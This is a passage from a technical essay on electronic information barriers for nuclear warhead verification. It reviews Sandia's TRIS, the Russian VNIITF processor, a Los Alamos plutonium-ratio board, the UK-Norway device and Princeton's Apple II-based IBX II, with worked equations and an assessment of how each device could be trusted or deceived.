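where $I_0$ is the intensity without shielding, $Z$ is the shielding's effective atomic number, $\rho\ell$ is its mass per unit area, and $\mu$ describes how strongly it absorbs at that energy. There are three unknowns, since $I_0$ depends on the amount of plutonium, so measurements at three energies should be enough to find them. In practice, the measured intensities were not precise enough. The program also had to fit the gamma rays that had lost a little energy by scattering in the shielding.

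Thick plutonium also absorbs its own radiation, so the detector receives gamma rays mainly from near the surface. Mitchell and Tolk therefore calculated the smallest amount of plutonium that could produce the observed spectrum. The estimate was about 330 grams for a thin plate containing 375 grams of plutonium-239, but only 290 grams for a solid ball containing 2,230 grams. With the 500-gram threshold of the AMS/IB, TRADS would have failed the ball even though it contained more than four times that amount. Using fewer detectors simplified the hardware but made the mass test much less accurate and the program harder to follow.

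The trusted processor was the part of TRADS that lasted. Sandia divided it into two computers, called the red side and the black side. The red side collects and analyses the secret data, while the black side handles only information that the inspector may see, such as operator commands and results. A steel plate separates them, and their only connection is an optical link. A single fault on either side should not be able to release a secret.

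Both sides used PC-104 boards, which Mitchell and Tolk considered easier to inspect than a laptop or desktop computer. The inspector could check the boards' software with a keyed hash. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the data gives a different fingerprint. The inspector enters a number, called the key, and the processor calculates a fingerprint from the key and its software together. The inspector then compares this with the fingerprint that the same key gives on an identical processor whose software is known to be correct. The inspector uses a new key each time so that a doctored device can't store the right answer in advance.

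However, the device calculates the hash of its own software. Someone could add a memory chip containing a clean copy of the software and alter the hardware to hash that copy while running a different program. The hash is therefore useful only if the inspector has other reasons to trust the hardware.

### Following a TRIS measurement

Sandia's next device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), used the same divided processor for template comparison. The method was already well tested, as Pantex, the American warhead assembly plant in Texas, had used a portable Sandia system since 1994 to confirm the identity of pits in containers. That experience was a good reason to keep the portable system's commercial sodium iodide detector, which is less precise than a germanium detector but does not need liquid nitrogen cooling. A 1997 version for arms control demonstrations relied on a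 laptop. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) considered the laptop hard to inspect.

A TRIS system first records background radiation with a tungsten shield in front of the detector. Welding rods containing a little thorium produce peaks at two known energies, which the program uses to set its energy scale. The operator then removes the shield and starts the measurement from a hand-held keypad connected to the black side. The black side turns the command into a whole number and sends it to the red side as light through pinholes in the steel plate.

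Each gamma ray that the detector absorbs produces a flash of light, which a photomultiplier tube converts into an electrical pulse. A commercial multichannel analyser outside the case measures the pulses and sorts them by energy. Sandia had replaced its backup battery with a resistor, so that it would lose the data when the power went off. The red side reads the resulting spectrum and merges it into 17 broad energy groups. (The later figure of 16 probably comes from combining two of them. A table in Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, has 16 groups, one of which covers two separate ranges.)

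The program then subtracts the background and calculates how far the measurement differs from the template, using a standard statistic called reduced chi-square:

$$\chi_r^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Here $M_i$ is the measured value in group $i$, $T_i$ is the template's value, $\sigma_i$ is the allowed uncertainty, and $N$ is the number of groups. The result should be about 1 if the differences are no larger than expected. TRIS passes anything below 4, so the typical difference may be up to twice the allowed uncertainty. The allowed uncertainty varies between groups because some isotopes differ naturally between genuine items. In Seager's table, it is only 1% for the group containing a major uranium-235 peak, but 30% for a uranium-232 group.

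Finally, the red side sends another whole number to the black side, which looks up a fixed message for that number and shows it on a four-line screen. The inspector learns no more from TRIS's text display than from a green light. Apart from whole numbers, only hash keys, fingerprints and public keys can cross the link, and only before the red side has any secret data.

TRIS also partly guards against the host replacing the stored template with a recording of a dummy. When the parties record a template, each supplies a random number. The red side combines the two numbers into a private key, signs the template with it, and loses the key when the power goes off. At later inspections, a matching public key shows whether the template is still the one the device signed. Neither party can sign a replacement using only its own number. But the signature cannot show that the original reference warhead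 was genuine, and both parties have to trust that the red side did not keep or leak the private key.

### A case that shows tampering

The TRIS processor sits in a fully welded stainless steel case, which blocks radio signals and makes tampering easier to detect. Metal crystals form in a random pattern as a weld cools, so an eddy-current scan of the welds can identify a particular case. The scan can also find holes that someone has drilled and repaired. Circuit boards covered in fine spiral tracks add further protection, because a drill entering through a connector would break a track. TRIS checks the tracks for breaks each time it starts.

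The case can show that nobody has opened the device since the first scan, but it also stops anyone from looking inside. An inspector must therefore be satisfied with the contents before the parties weld the case shut.

In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) found three weaknesses in the original TRIS. The commercial analyser was outside the protective case, the hash did not cover the contents of a programmable logic chip, and each scan of the case took about 20 minutes. Sandia moved the analyser inside the case in the next version, NG-TRIS. To check the case faster, the team tried heating its surface with a flash and recording how it cooled. This took a few seconds and found all but the smallest of the repaired holes in a test case.

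The programmable chip took more work because the commercial tools for reading its configuration were themselves hard to authenticate, so the Sandia team wrote its own. The program had to read the chip in blocks of 304 bits and rearrange them differently depending on their address before including them in the hash. Adding the chip's configuration to the hash made the check more complete, but the inspector then had another program to understand.

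Sandia has continued to develop the system. Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, put the red and black sides in separate cases and turned the circuit boards so that inspectors could X-ray them more easily. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* extends the red-black split to who supplies which parts.

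The table shows the main processing hardware listed by Kütt and Glaser, who do not include TRADS. In the table, DOS means ROM-DOS 6.22.

| System | Processor | Word size | Clock | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186, FPGA | 16-bit | 6–25 MHz | Custom software |
| AMS/IB | Intel 386SX | 32-bit | 25 MHz | DOS |
| AMS/IB | Intel 486DX | 32-bit | 66 MHz | DOS / Windows |
| NG-AMS, data collection | x86 | 32-bit | Not given | Windows XP |
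| NG-AMS, barrier | 8051 | 8-bit | 12 MHz | Custom software |
| TRIS | 586 | 32-bit | Not given | DOS |
| NG-TRIS | AMD 586, FPGA | 32-bit | 133 MHz | DOS |

### A Russian laboratory's alternative

Engineers at VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Snezhinsk, examined Sandia's trusted processor and then began to develop their own. *Trusted Processor*, by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, including Keith Tolk, who had worked on the Sandia device, describes the design. They do not list what they found in Sandia's processor. Sandia had chosen its PC-104 boards for being easy to inspect, but the Russian engineers rejected such boards as not inspectable enough. The boards require an operating system. They also have several layers of wiring, which hide many of the connections, and chips with contacts underneath, where an examiner cannot see them.

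VNIITF set itself much stricter limits. Its processor would have no operating system, and the programmers would write the software in assembly language. The circuit boards would have only two layers, so that an examiner could follow every track without X-rays. The result would always appear after the same length of time, so that timing could not leak information. VNIITF refused to hide stray signals with a noise generator, because any extra transmitter would make the inspector suspicious, and relied on shielding and filters instead.

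The two laboratories also disagreed about the case. VNIITF wanted one that opened easily, so that both parties could see and remove the circuit boards. Detectors at the joints would erase the secret data and cut power to the measuring equipment if anyone opened the case during a measurement. The contents of such a case are easier to examine than those of a welded one, but it has more joints through which signals can escape and more places to tamper with.

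Kryukov and colleagues assumed that any electronic component might contain a "shadow processor" that could change the result, and admitted that documentation could not rule this out. Their answer was to shield the device so that nobody could send a signal to activate the processor. Shielding would stop a radio command, but not a switch that responds to the warhead's own radiation, which the device has to let in.

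VNIITF also wanted a processor that could perform at least 100 million floating-point operations per second to analyse gamma spectra, far more than an 8051 can. It judged programmable logic the best option because both parties could read the source code for the hardware as well as the software, although development would take a long time. It also preferred digital signal processors, which are designed for fast repeated calculations, to general-purpose processors. Either choice would have removed the personal-computer boards and the operating system, but the inspector would still have had to trust a complex modern chip.

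## Testing plutonium with a microcontroller

A device that examines only a small part of the gamma spectrum needs far less computing power than VNIITF asked for. It can calculate the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 from two neighbouring peaks. Los Alamos designed a single circuit board to do this, and Britain and Norway built a portable device around an 8-bit microcontroller to make the same measurement.

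A low ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 suggests that the plutonium was made for weapons. Plutonium-239 forms first in a reactor, and plutonium-240 builds up as the fuel stays in longer. Weapon designers want little plutonium-240 because it releases neutrons spontaneously, and these can start the chain reaction too early.

### From two peaks to a single bit

Plutonium-240 emits gamma rays with an energy of about 642 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and plutonium-239 emits some at about 646 keV. The number that a detector counts at either energy is

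$$I = N\cdot\frac{\ln 2}{T}\cdot B\cdot\varepsilon\cdot t,$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms of the isotope and $T$ is its half-life. The branching ratio $B$ is the fraction of decays that produce that gamma ray, the efficiency $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of those gamma rays that the detector records, and $t$ is the counting time. Dividing the equation for 642 keV by the one for 646 keV, and rearranging, gives the formula that Karpius and Williams use:

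$$R=\frac{N_{240}}{N_{239}}=\frac{I_{642}}{I_{646}}\cdot\frac{T_{240}}{T_{239}}\cdot\frac{B_{646}}{B_{642}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_{646}}{\varepsilon_{642}}.$$

The two energies are so close that Karpius and Williams treat the efficiencies as equal. A steel container also absorbs nearly the same fraction of both kinds of gamma ray, so nobody needs to know exactly what lies between the plutonium and the detector. This makes the ratio much easier to measure than the mass, which TRADS could estimate only by also working out the shielding.

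The table below shows hypothetical detector counts after the program has removed the background. The half-lives and branching ratios are rounded values from standard nuclear data tables.

| | Plutonium-240 | Plutonium-239 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray energy | 642 keV | 646 keV |
| Half-life | 6,561 years | 24,110 years |
| Branching ratio | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Counts in this example | 2,000 | 10,000 |

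The ratio is then

$$R = \frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000}\times\frac{6{,}561}{24{,}110}\times\frac{1.50}{1.25}\times 1 \approx 0.065.$$

The figure of 0.065 is below the threshold of 0.1 that several earlier systems used, so the device stores a 1 for a pass and turns on the green light. The figure never leaves the device.

The device could skip the division, because with these constants $R$ is below 0.1 whenever $1{,}000\times I_{642}$ is less than $306\times I_{646}$. In the example, 2,000,000 is less than 3,060,000, so the object passes.

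Radioactive decay is random, so the counts vary from one measurement to the next. An object with a true ratio of 0.095 should pass. But if the detector recorded only about 1,000 counts at 646 keV, random variation alone would make the object fail about one time in five. With ten times as many counts, it would fail less than one time in a hundred. Background radiation adds more variation, so a real device would have to count for longer to achieve these failure rates.

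The test also needs a germanium detector, because the two peaks are only 4 keV apart. A sodium iodide detector like the one in TRIS would spread each peak over about 45 keV and merge them.

### Fixed windows in place of curves

In a real spectrum, gamma rays from other isotopes overlap the 642 keV peak. Programs often separate such peaks by fitting curves to them, which takes a lot of code. Karpius and Williams instead add up the counts inside fixed energy windows and correct the totals with a few subtractions.

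The program first has to match the detector's channels to energies, because the electronics can drift. It looks for the 662 keV peak of americium-241, which builds up in plutonium as plutonium-241 decays. It draws a parabola through the highest channel and its two neighbours and takes the top of the parabola as the centre of the peak.

The program then places windows around 642, 646 and 662 keV, with a narrow background strip on each side of every window. It averages the counts in each strip, draws a straight line between the two averages, and subtracts the counts below the line.

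Only the 646 keV peak is free of other gamma rays. Plutonium-239 also emits gamma rays at 659 and 665 keV, which overlap with the americium peak. Their strength relative to the 646 keV peak is fixed, so the program can calculate their counts and subtract them. It corrects the 642 keV window similarly, by subtracting the contributions of plutonium-239 and americium. It does not use the peaks near 652 keV because cadmium can emit a gamma ray of about that energy when it captures neutrons.

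A host that knew the method could exploit these subtractions. Caesium-137 also emits gamma rays at about 662 keV, so a caesium source hidden in the container would make the program overestimate the americium. The program would then subtract too much from the 642 keV window and find too little plutonium-240, so plutonium that should fail might pass. The designers could add a check on the exact position of the 662 keV peak, since the caesium and americium energies differ by about 0.7 keV, but both sides would then have more code to read.

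### Counting neutrons with logic chips

The Los Alamos board would also count neutrons to estimate how much plutonium is present. Basic logic chips, of a type in use since the 1960s, can do the counting without any software. Each neutron produces a pulse, which moves along a chain of flip-flops, circuits that hold one bit each. Whenever a new pulse arrives, the circuit counts how many earlier ones are still in the chain. Neutrons from the same fission arrive almost together, so their pulses tend to be in the chain at the same time. Other logic chips tally these counts and convert them into the rates of single neutrons, pairs and triples.

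These three rates depend on three unknowns. One is the amount of plutonium-240. Another is the number of extra fissions that the neutrons cause in the rest of the plutonium. The third is the number of neutrons that come from alpha particles striking light elements such as oxygen. Because two other plutonium isotopes also fission spontaneously, the calculation gives an effective amount of plutonium-240:

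$$^{240}\mathrm{Pu}_{\mathrm{eff}} = 2.52\;^{238}\mathrm{Pu} + {}^{240}\mathrm{Pu} + 1.68\;^{242}\mathrm{Pu}.$$

Karpius and Williams could not remove floating-point arithmetic because solving the equations involves dividing numbers that are not whole. They tried working backwards from the acceptable amounts of plutonium-240 to the acceptable rates, which engineers could have stored in the device in advance. But the equations are non-linear, and the reversed versions were just as complicated.

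They also failed to remove floating-point arithmetic from the gamma-ray program, because they could not easily convert the branching ratios to whole numbers without losing accuracy. They did not consider this a problem, since the neutron calculation needed floating-point arithmetic anyway. However, the comparison of 2,000,000 with 3,060,000 above uses only whole numbers, and the same scaling works for the subtractions, so a board that tested only the isotope ratio could probably use a simpler processor.

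The board also compares the effective amount of plutonium-240 with a fixed threshold, which gives a second pass or fail. Together, the two results set a minimum for plutonium-239. If there is at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and the threshold for plutonium-240 is 50 grams, an object that passes both tests must contain roughly 500 grams of plutonium-239 or more. However, very pure plutonium can fail even when there is more of it than that. Two kilograms with 2% plutonium-240 contain only 40 grams of that isotope, which is below the threshold.

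A single 32-bit processor would do both calculations and also control the lights. NG-AMS used a separate 8051 for its output, and omitting it leaves the inspector with fewer parts to examine. But the host loses a useful layer of protection, because the processor holding the secret spectrum is then connected directly to the lights, and a faulty or altered program could leak data by flashing them.

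Karpius and Williams tried their gamma-ray program on four data sets, covering plutonium with low and high proportions of plutonium-240, each with good and poor counting statistics. The results were comparable with those of FRAM, a much more advanced Los Alamos program for the same task. This is encouraging, but four data sets are too few to show how often the method would give a wrong result near the threshold. Their test program was in C++, although they recommend assembly language, and the board itself remained a design study.

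### A device that two countries designed together

Britain and Norway began working together on warhead verification in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes this as the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had attempted such research together. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to acquire them. The engineers therefore had to design a device for measuring warheads without discussing anything secret about them.

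The British and Norwegian teams agreed on one design and built two prototypes from it. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, built one of them, and two Norwegian research institutes built the other. Each prototype had a germanium detector connected to a lightweight, battery-powered electronic unit made from standard commercial parts. A green light meant the unit had found the declared material, and a red light meant it had not found enough. The unit then deleted its data.

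Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module of the unit and could then examine the removed module. Norway and the United Kingdom thought the inspector might also be allowed to check the modules after the measurement, except the one that had processed the data. This exception is important because that module controls which light comes on.

*Vintage Verification* (Kütt and Glaser, 2017) describes a later version with separate boards for the digital circuits, the analogue circuits, and the low and high voltages. An ATmega2560, an 8-bit microcontroller familiar to hobbyists from Arduino boards, analyses the data. A smaller chip, the ATtiny13A, controls the timing of the analogue circuit. The partners published the circuit diagrams, parts list and software, so an outsider can study the design.

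The ATmega2560 has no floating-point circuits, so it has to do any floating-point arithmetic in software. Karpius and Williams had wanted a 32-bit processor with such circuits. The ATmega2560 is much simpler, but the device measures only gamma rays and does not have to solve the neutron equations.

The partners also wrote the device's software in two languages to find out whether one version was easier to authenticate. One version is in Ada, a compiled language common in aircraft and defence systems, and the other is in assembly language. Both do the same calculation. This was a good way to examine the dispute over compilers, but Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the comparison without giving a result.

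### From cobalt to plutonium

The prototypes initially tested for cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope unrelated to Norway's or Britain's treaty obligations on weapons. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, using cobalt-60 instead of plutonium let the two teams discuss every technical problem freely.

In June 2009, Britain and Norway used both prototypes in an exercise in Norway. Norway played a fictional nuclear state called Torland, which was dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The devices worked, but the teams only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment. The exercise therefore showed that people could use such a device during an inspection, but it did not test whether two states that distrust each other could accept it.

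Detecting cobalt-60 is also much easier than measuring plutonium isotopes. Cobalt-60 has two strong, widely separated gamma-ray peaks, while the plutonium test depends on weak peaks that overlap with others. The partners had to develop the full plutonium analysis after 2010.

In autumn 2012, the team used the device to measure plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, in the presence of inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority. The samples had a range of isotope ratios, and each weighed hundreds of grams. The team then changed the device to make it more accurate. In 2014, they tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised reference samples of known composition.

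Norway and the United Kingdom reported in 2015 that the device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. They used the tests to estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail an object, but their paper doesn't give those error rates. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the device is accurate enough for a treaty. The rates would depend on how close an object is to the threshold, so a single average could be misleading.

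Reistad, Syed and other Norwegian researchers (2019) later re-examined the method in *Investigating the method of UK*. They analysed data from the device's development and found a few discrepancies in how the program fitted the peaks. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and studied how other radioactive sources could distort the result. Reistad's institute had helped build the original prototype, so this criticism came partly from inside the project.

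*Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies* (Syed, Hustveit and colleagues, 2021) applied the same calculation to used reactor fuel. The preliminary results agreed well with those of a version of FRAM, though other radioactive isotopes in the fuel caused some discrepancies. Used fuel is a demanding test because it contains many of these isotopes, including a lot of caesium-137. But it is very different from a warhead, and comparing two programs on the same data does not test the detector or the electronics.

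Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, described the device's purpose as learning how two parties can build and maintain confidence in verification equipment. The partners did not present it as ready for use. Reistad also said that researchers had explored only a few ways to build and maintain such confidence and that few laboratories were working on the problem.

### What the published design leaves closed

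A published circuit diagram shows how the chips are connected, but not what is inside them. Kütt and Glaser object that the ATmega2560's design is closed, which could make both certification and authentication difficult. An inspector can read the published program and compare it with the one in the device, but can't use the published documents to rule out an extra circuit in the microcontroller that changes the result.

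The host also has reason to worry about this chip, because its flash memory keeps data when the power is off. Part of a secret spectrum could remain there after a measurement. The unit is supposed to delete its data, but the host would have to trust the deletion. This would make it even harder to persuade a host to release the data-processing module afterwards. A chip without writable permanent memory would be better for both sides.

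The detector is a complex commercial product that must be cooled to very low temperatures, which makes it awkward to use outside a laboratory. It is also separate from the electronic unit, so checking the unit does not verify the detector or its cable. If someone altered the detector's amplifier to produce false pulses, even perfect electronics would analyse them and turn on the wrong light.

A germanium detector also collects a detailed spectrum even when the test doesn't need one. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that gamma measurements of a bare plutonium core give a good estimate of its outer radius as well as its isotope ratio. Adding neutron measurements can reveal the thickness of a spherical shell. The Los Alamos design would reduce the secret data by recording only the range from about 630 to 670 keV. This seems a sensible restriction for any device that tests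 only the isotope ratio, although the detector would still respond to gamma rays outside that range.

### Interpreting the light

Kütt and Glaser quote a Russian weapons expert's reaction to an American demonstration in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it." Even with complete trust in the electronics, the expert would have found it hard to know what the light proved.

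In *An in-depth case study*, Beaumont, Day and colleagues modelled an inspection with the UK-Norway device. In their description, the device shows a green light only if it finds five expected peaks in the spectrum and an isotope ratio below a threshold, which the model sets at 0.1. Otherwise it shows a red light, which could mean that there is no plutonium, that the plutonium has the wrong composition, or that thick shielding has weakened the peaks.

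When the team measured reference samples, it knew the right answer in advance. An inspector facing a sealed container does not, and has to combine the light with other evidence. If $W$ means that the object is a genuine warhead, $F$ that it is a fake and $G$ that the light is green, then

$$\frac{P(W\mid G)}{P(F\mid G)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(G\mid W)}{P(G\mid F)}.$$

Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the object is genuine, the device gives the wrong result 5% of the time, and any fake would contain no weapons-grade plutonium. A green light then raises the chance that the object is genuine to 99.4%, and a red light lowers it to 32%. Across 1,000 genuine warheads, the inspector would see about 50 red lights. Repeating the measurement would help if the errors were random, but not if something in the container caused the same error every time.

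A fake made with weapons-grade plutonium would produce a green light about as often as a warhead, so the last fraction would be 1 and the inspector's estimate would stay at 90%. Because the UK-Norway device does not measure mass, a lump much smaller than a warhead's core might be enough to turn the light green. The samples at Dounreay weighed only hundreds of grams.

The inspector might narrow the possibilities by learning more about the container and the building. Norway and the United Kingdom tried this in another exercise in December 2010, with Norway as the inspector. The British hosts would not discuss how the containers were made and gave the inspectors no plans of the building. The Norwegians could not judge how vulnerable the detector was to deception and left without a suitable plan for using it.

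Random selection would not solve this problem either, because the host could leave the devices alone and put different plutonium in the container, which no examination of the devices would reveal. Beaumont and colleagues therefore recommend a portal monitor, a radiation detector that checks what people carry in and out of the facility. But in the 2009 exercise, the inspectors monitored everything that entered or left the dismantling area except sealed containers that the host had declared to hold the weapon or its parts. They would have missed a substitute that was already in one of those containers.

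## Comparing radiation templates on an Apple II

Template comparison works with a simple sodium iodide detector. It requires less computation than the UK-Norway device because the computer does not have to separate overlapping peaks or calculate an isotope ratio. Researchers at Princeton University built two simple template-comparison devices, one around a modern circuit board and the other around an Apple II home computer.

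### Open software on a closed board

*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, 2016) describes the first device, the Information Barrier Experimental, or IBX. It connected the detector almost directly to a Red Pitaya, a small commercial computer board that can measure a voltage 125 million times per second. Traditional systems first pass each detector pulse through several circuits that amplify and reshape it. An FPGA on the Red Pitaya captured 384 measurements of each pulse, covering about 3 microseconds, and the software added them up to find the gamma ray's energy. The only other board supplied high voltage to the photomultiplier tube and connected the buttons and lights. The parts cost about $700.

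To compare two spectra, IBX used a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which took about five lines of code. For each energy $E$, the program calculates the fraction of counts at or below $E$ in the measurement, $F_M(E)$, and in the template, $F_T(E)$. It then takes the largest difference:

$$D=\max_E\,|F_M(E)-F_T(E)|.$$

Kütt and colleagues measured a cobalt-60 source 50 times, for a minute each time. They did the same with a weak caesium-137 source nearby, which added about 7% to the count rate. $D$ averaged 0.004 for the cobalt alone and 0.016 with the caesium, with a standard deviation of 0.003 in both cases. They set the threshold at 0.010 and considered the results reliable. But the threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so if the results followed a normal curve, about one in 44 would fall on the wrong side.

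IBX had few parts but was not easy to inspect. The Red Pitaya's main chip combines the FPGA with two ARM processor cores running at 866 MHz, and the board runs Linux. The team published its software and the design of its own board, but the processor, the Red Pitaya's circuit and the file that configures the FPGA were proprietary, although the manufacturer had advertised "open instruments for everyone". IBX also saved a record of every pulse on a memory card, which helped with debugging, but no host would accept such a record.

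The journal version, *Information barrier experimental* (2018), claims that the device enables comprehensive authentication studies of its hardware and software. The claim is too strong for the hardware, because the published documents do not show what is inside the main chip. In 2016, Kütt and colleagues themselves called the Red Pitaya an interim solution.

### A computer from the early 1980s

For their second device, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe and a 6502 processor, both made in the early 1980s. The 6502 runs at 1 MHz and handles eight bits at a time. It has 4,237 transistors, 1,019 of which act only as resistors. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other microprocessor is better understood at this level.

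The Apple IIe has eight slots for expansion cards, and IBX II uses two cards designed at Princeton. One supplies high voltage to the photomultiplier tube. The other amplifies and smooths the detector's pulses, then converts their heights into numbers. This second card's control logic uses only three types of simple logic chip. The group publishes the circuits and the program in its nuclearfutureslab collection on GitHub.

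The program is in assembly language, takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. NG-AMS, the American system that ran Windows, had about 100,000 times as much software. Instructions for the 6502 are one to three bytes long, so the IBX II program should contain roughly 2,000 of them. A small team could realistically check that many line by line. The team would also have to read the software in the Apple's own read-only memory, or show that the device never uses it.

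### From a pulse to a spectrum

Kütt and Glaser set the amplifier so that a gamma ray of 3 megaelectronvolts (MeV) produces a pulse of about 10 volts. A peak-hold circuit holds the pulse's highest voltage steady while a converter turns it into a 12-bit number. The processor reads only the top eight bits, which identify one of 256 channels, and adds one to that channel's count. A second read operation resets the circuit for the next pulse.

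Each channel covers nearly 12 keV. This coarseness does little harm because the sodium iodide crystal blurs the peaks by more than that. Kütt and Glaser compared IBX II with a modern commercial analyser and found that the two performed essentially the same.

Processing one gamma ray takes about 50 microseconds, during which the device cannot detect another. At 1 MHz, this is only 50 ticks of the processor's clock, enough for perhaps a dozen instructions. Kütt and Glaser expect about 2,000 counts per second from a warhead one metre away. If $\lambda$ is the count rate and $t$ the processing time, the chance that another gamma ray arrives too soon is

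$$p=1-e^{-\lambda t}=1-e^{-2000\times 0.00005}=1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%.$$

Kütt and Glaser use the term "pile-up" for gamma rays that arrive too close together for the device to process separately. Many of these gamma rays go uncounted, which slows the measurement without favouring any energy. Others arrive so close together that their pulses merge, and the device may record the wrong energy. The first IBX could recognise merged pulses by their shape and reject them. IBX II can't do this because it keeps only the peak voltage.

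The measurement ends after 262,144 counts, or $2^{18}$. At 2,000 counts per second, this takes 131 seconds.

The program then calibrates the energy scale. As in TRIS, welding rods containing thorium around the detector emit gamma rays at 2.614 MeV. To find the resulting peak, the program searches for a window in which the average channel of the counts matches the window's centre. It then rescales the spectrum so that the peak falls in channel 226, and uses a stored table to correct for the detector's uneven response. The device can do all of this by multiplying and dividing whole numbers, without floating-point arithmetic.

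The device collects so many counts because of the calibration. The comparison would work with hundreds, but the calibration relies on the thorium peak, which is small. Even with 262,144 counts in total, the peak's central channel held only about 130.

### Comparing twelve numbers

Finally, the program merges the channels into 12 broad energy bins and compares them with the template, using a simpler version of the TRIS formula:

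$$\chi^2=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{(M_i-T_i)^2}{T_i}.$$

$M_i$ and $T_i$ are again the measured and template values, which here are plain counts. A count of $T_i$ varies randomly by about $\sqrt{T_i}$, so each bin should add roughly 1 to the score if the object matches. The total count is fixed, so the first 11 bins determine the twelfth, and a matching object should score about 11 on average.

The following example is invented and has only three bins. In the last column, an added source supplies 2% of the counts, all in bin 2, and there is no random variation.

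| | Template | Matching object | Object with added source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 | 10,000 | 10,050 | 9,800 |
| Bin 2 | 2,500 | 2,460 | 2,708 |
| Bin 3 | 400 | 390 | 392 |
| Total | 12,900 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
| $\chi^2$ | 0 | 1.14 | 21.47 |

For the matching object, the score is $50^2/10{,}000+40^2/2{,}500+10^2/400=1.14$. The added source raises bin 2 and lowers the others, because the device stops counting at the same total. With three bins, random variation alone would give a score as high as 21.47 only about twice in 100,000 measurements. With 20 times as many counts, close to what IBX II collects, the same 2% would give a score of about 430.

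This sensitivity could become a problem with real warheads, because two genuine ones may differ slightly in age or manufacture. *Punched-Out!!* (Barak, Glaser and colleagues, 2018) gives the 12 template numbers for a 4.5-kilogram solid plutonium ball, including one bin with 88,437 counts. A real difference of 2% in that bin alone would add 35 to the score. The TRIS formula allows for such differences, but the IBX II formula allows only for random variation. Kütt and Glaser say the parties could change the bins and their weights, and would have to negotiate the threshold.

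In their example, Glaser and colleagues use a threshold of 30 and estimate that a matching object's score would exceed it about 0.1% of the time. An exact calculation gives 0.16%, or about one measurement in 630. Both figures assume a very accurate template. If the parties recorded the template in a single measurement of the same length, the template's random variation would double the average score, and a matching object would fail about 18% of the time.

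Although counting stops at a fixed total, the result still partly reflects how strongly the object radiates. The thorium rods emit gamma rays at a constant rate, and a weaker object takes longer to measure, so the rods contribute a larger share of the counts. In the plutonium ball's template, bin 11 contains 2,045 counts, mostly from the rods. An object half as strong would raise that number enough to add hundreds to the score. Natural background radiation has a similar effect, so moving the device to another room could make a genuine object fail. Kütt and Glaser planned in 2017 to add background subtraction, but it is not among the functions they listed in 2019.

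### Three hundred cobalt measurements

To test IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used two small cobalt-60 sources as the valid item. For the invalid item, they added a caesium-137 source four times as far from the detector. They measured each arrangement 150 times. The scores formed two clearly separate groups, one on each side of a threshold of 100 that they describe as arbitrary.

The result shows that a 1 MHz processor can collect a spectrum and detect a small change in it, but it does not give an error rate for a real inspection. The team made the template by averaging 150 measurements of the valid item, and apparently then tested those same 150 against it. Each measurement contributed less than 1% of the template, so this reuse hardly affects the scores, but it means that the experiment did not check whether a template still works months later. Detecting added caesium is also easier than detecting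 a fake designed to match the template.

The 2019 experiment used no warhead or plutonium. Glaser and colleagues later reported 100 measurements of the plutonium ball, taken in August 2017 at the Device Assembly Facility, a US government nuclear site in Nevada. Every score was well below 30. Their notes refer to the first IBX for the equipment, so the results are evidence for the 12-bin comparison, not for the Apple II. They compared the ball only with its own template and did not test whether a different object could pass as the ball.

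### Could a 1970s chip contain a hidden switch?

Kütt and Glaser argue that it is implausible for a chip from the 1970s to contain a flaw that could defeat their device. MOS Technology launched the 6502 in 1975. To rig it, its designers would have had to guess more than 40 years ahead how a program would store a gamma spectrum and which comparison would turn on the light. They would also have had to hide the extra circuit among about 4,000 transistors that hobbyists later mapped one by one.

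This is a strong argument about the original design, although the chip does have behaviour that its manual leaves out. Its instruction codes are one byte long, and the manual defines 151 of the 256 possible values. Many of the others do something too, usually as a side effect of how the designers wired the chip. But programmers have had decades to find and list these effects, and the two sides could reject any program that uses an undefined code.

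Kütt and Glaser also argue that such limited hardware makes hidden software features extremely difficult to implement, but this is less convincing. Seven bytes of 6502 code can load one channel's count, compare it with a fixed number and skip the test if the count is high enough. The secret template is only 288 bits, which even a very slow computer could leak quickly by flashing a light. Being able to read the whole program protects the inspector and the host better than the processor's slowness does.

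In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), Glaser goes further and says it would be basically impossible to build a backdoor into such simple chips. That may be true of chips made in 1980, but an inspector also has to know that the chip in the device is one of them.

### New chips and false labels

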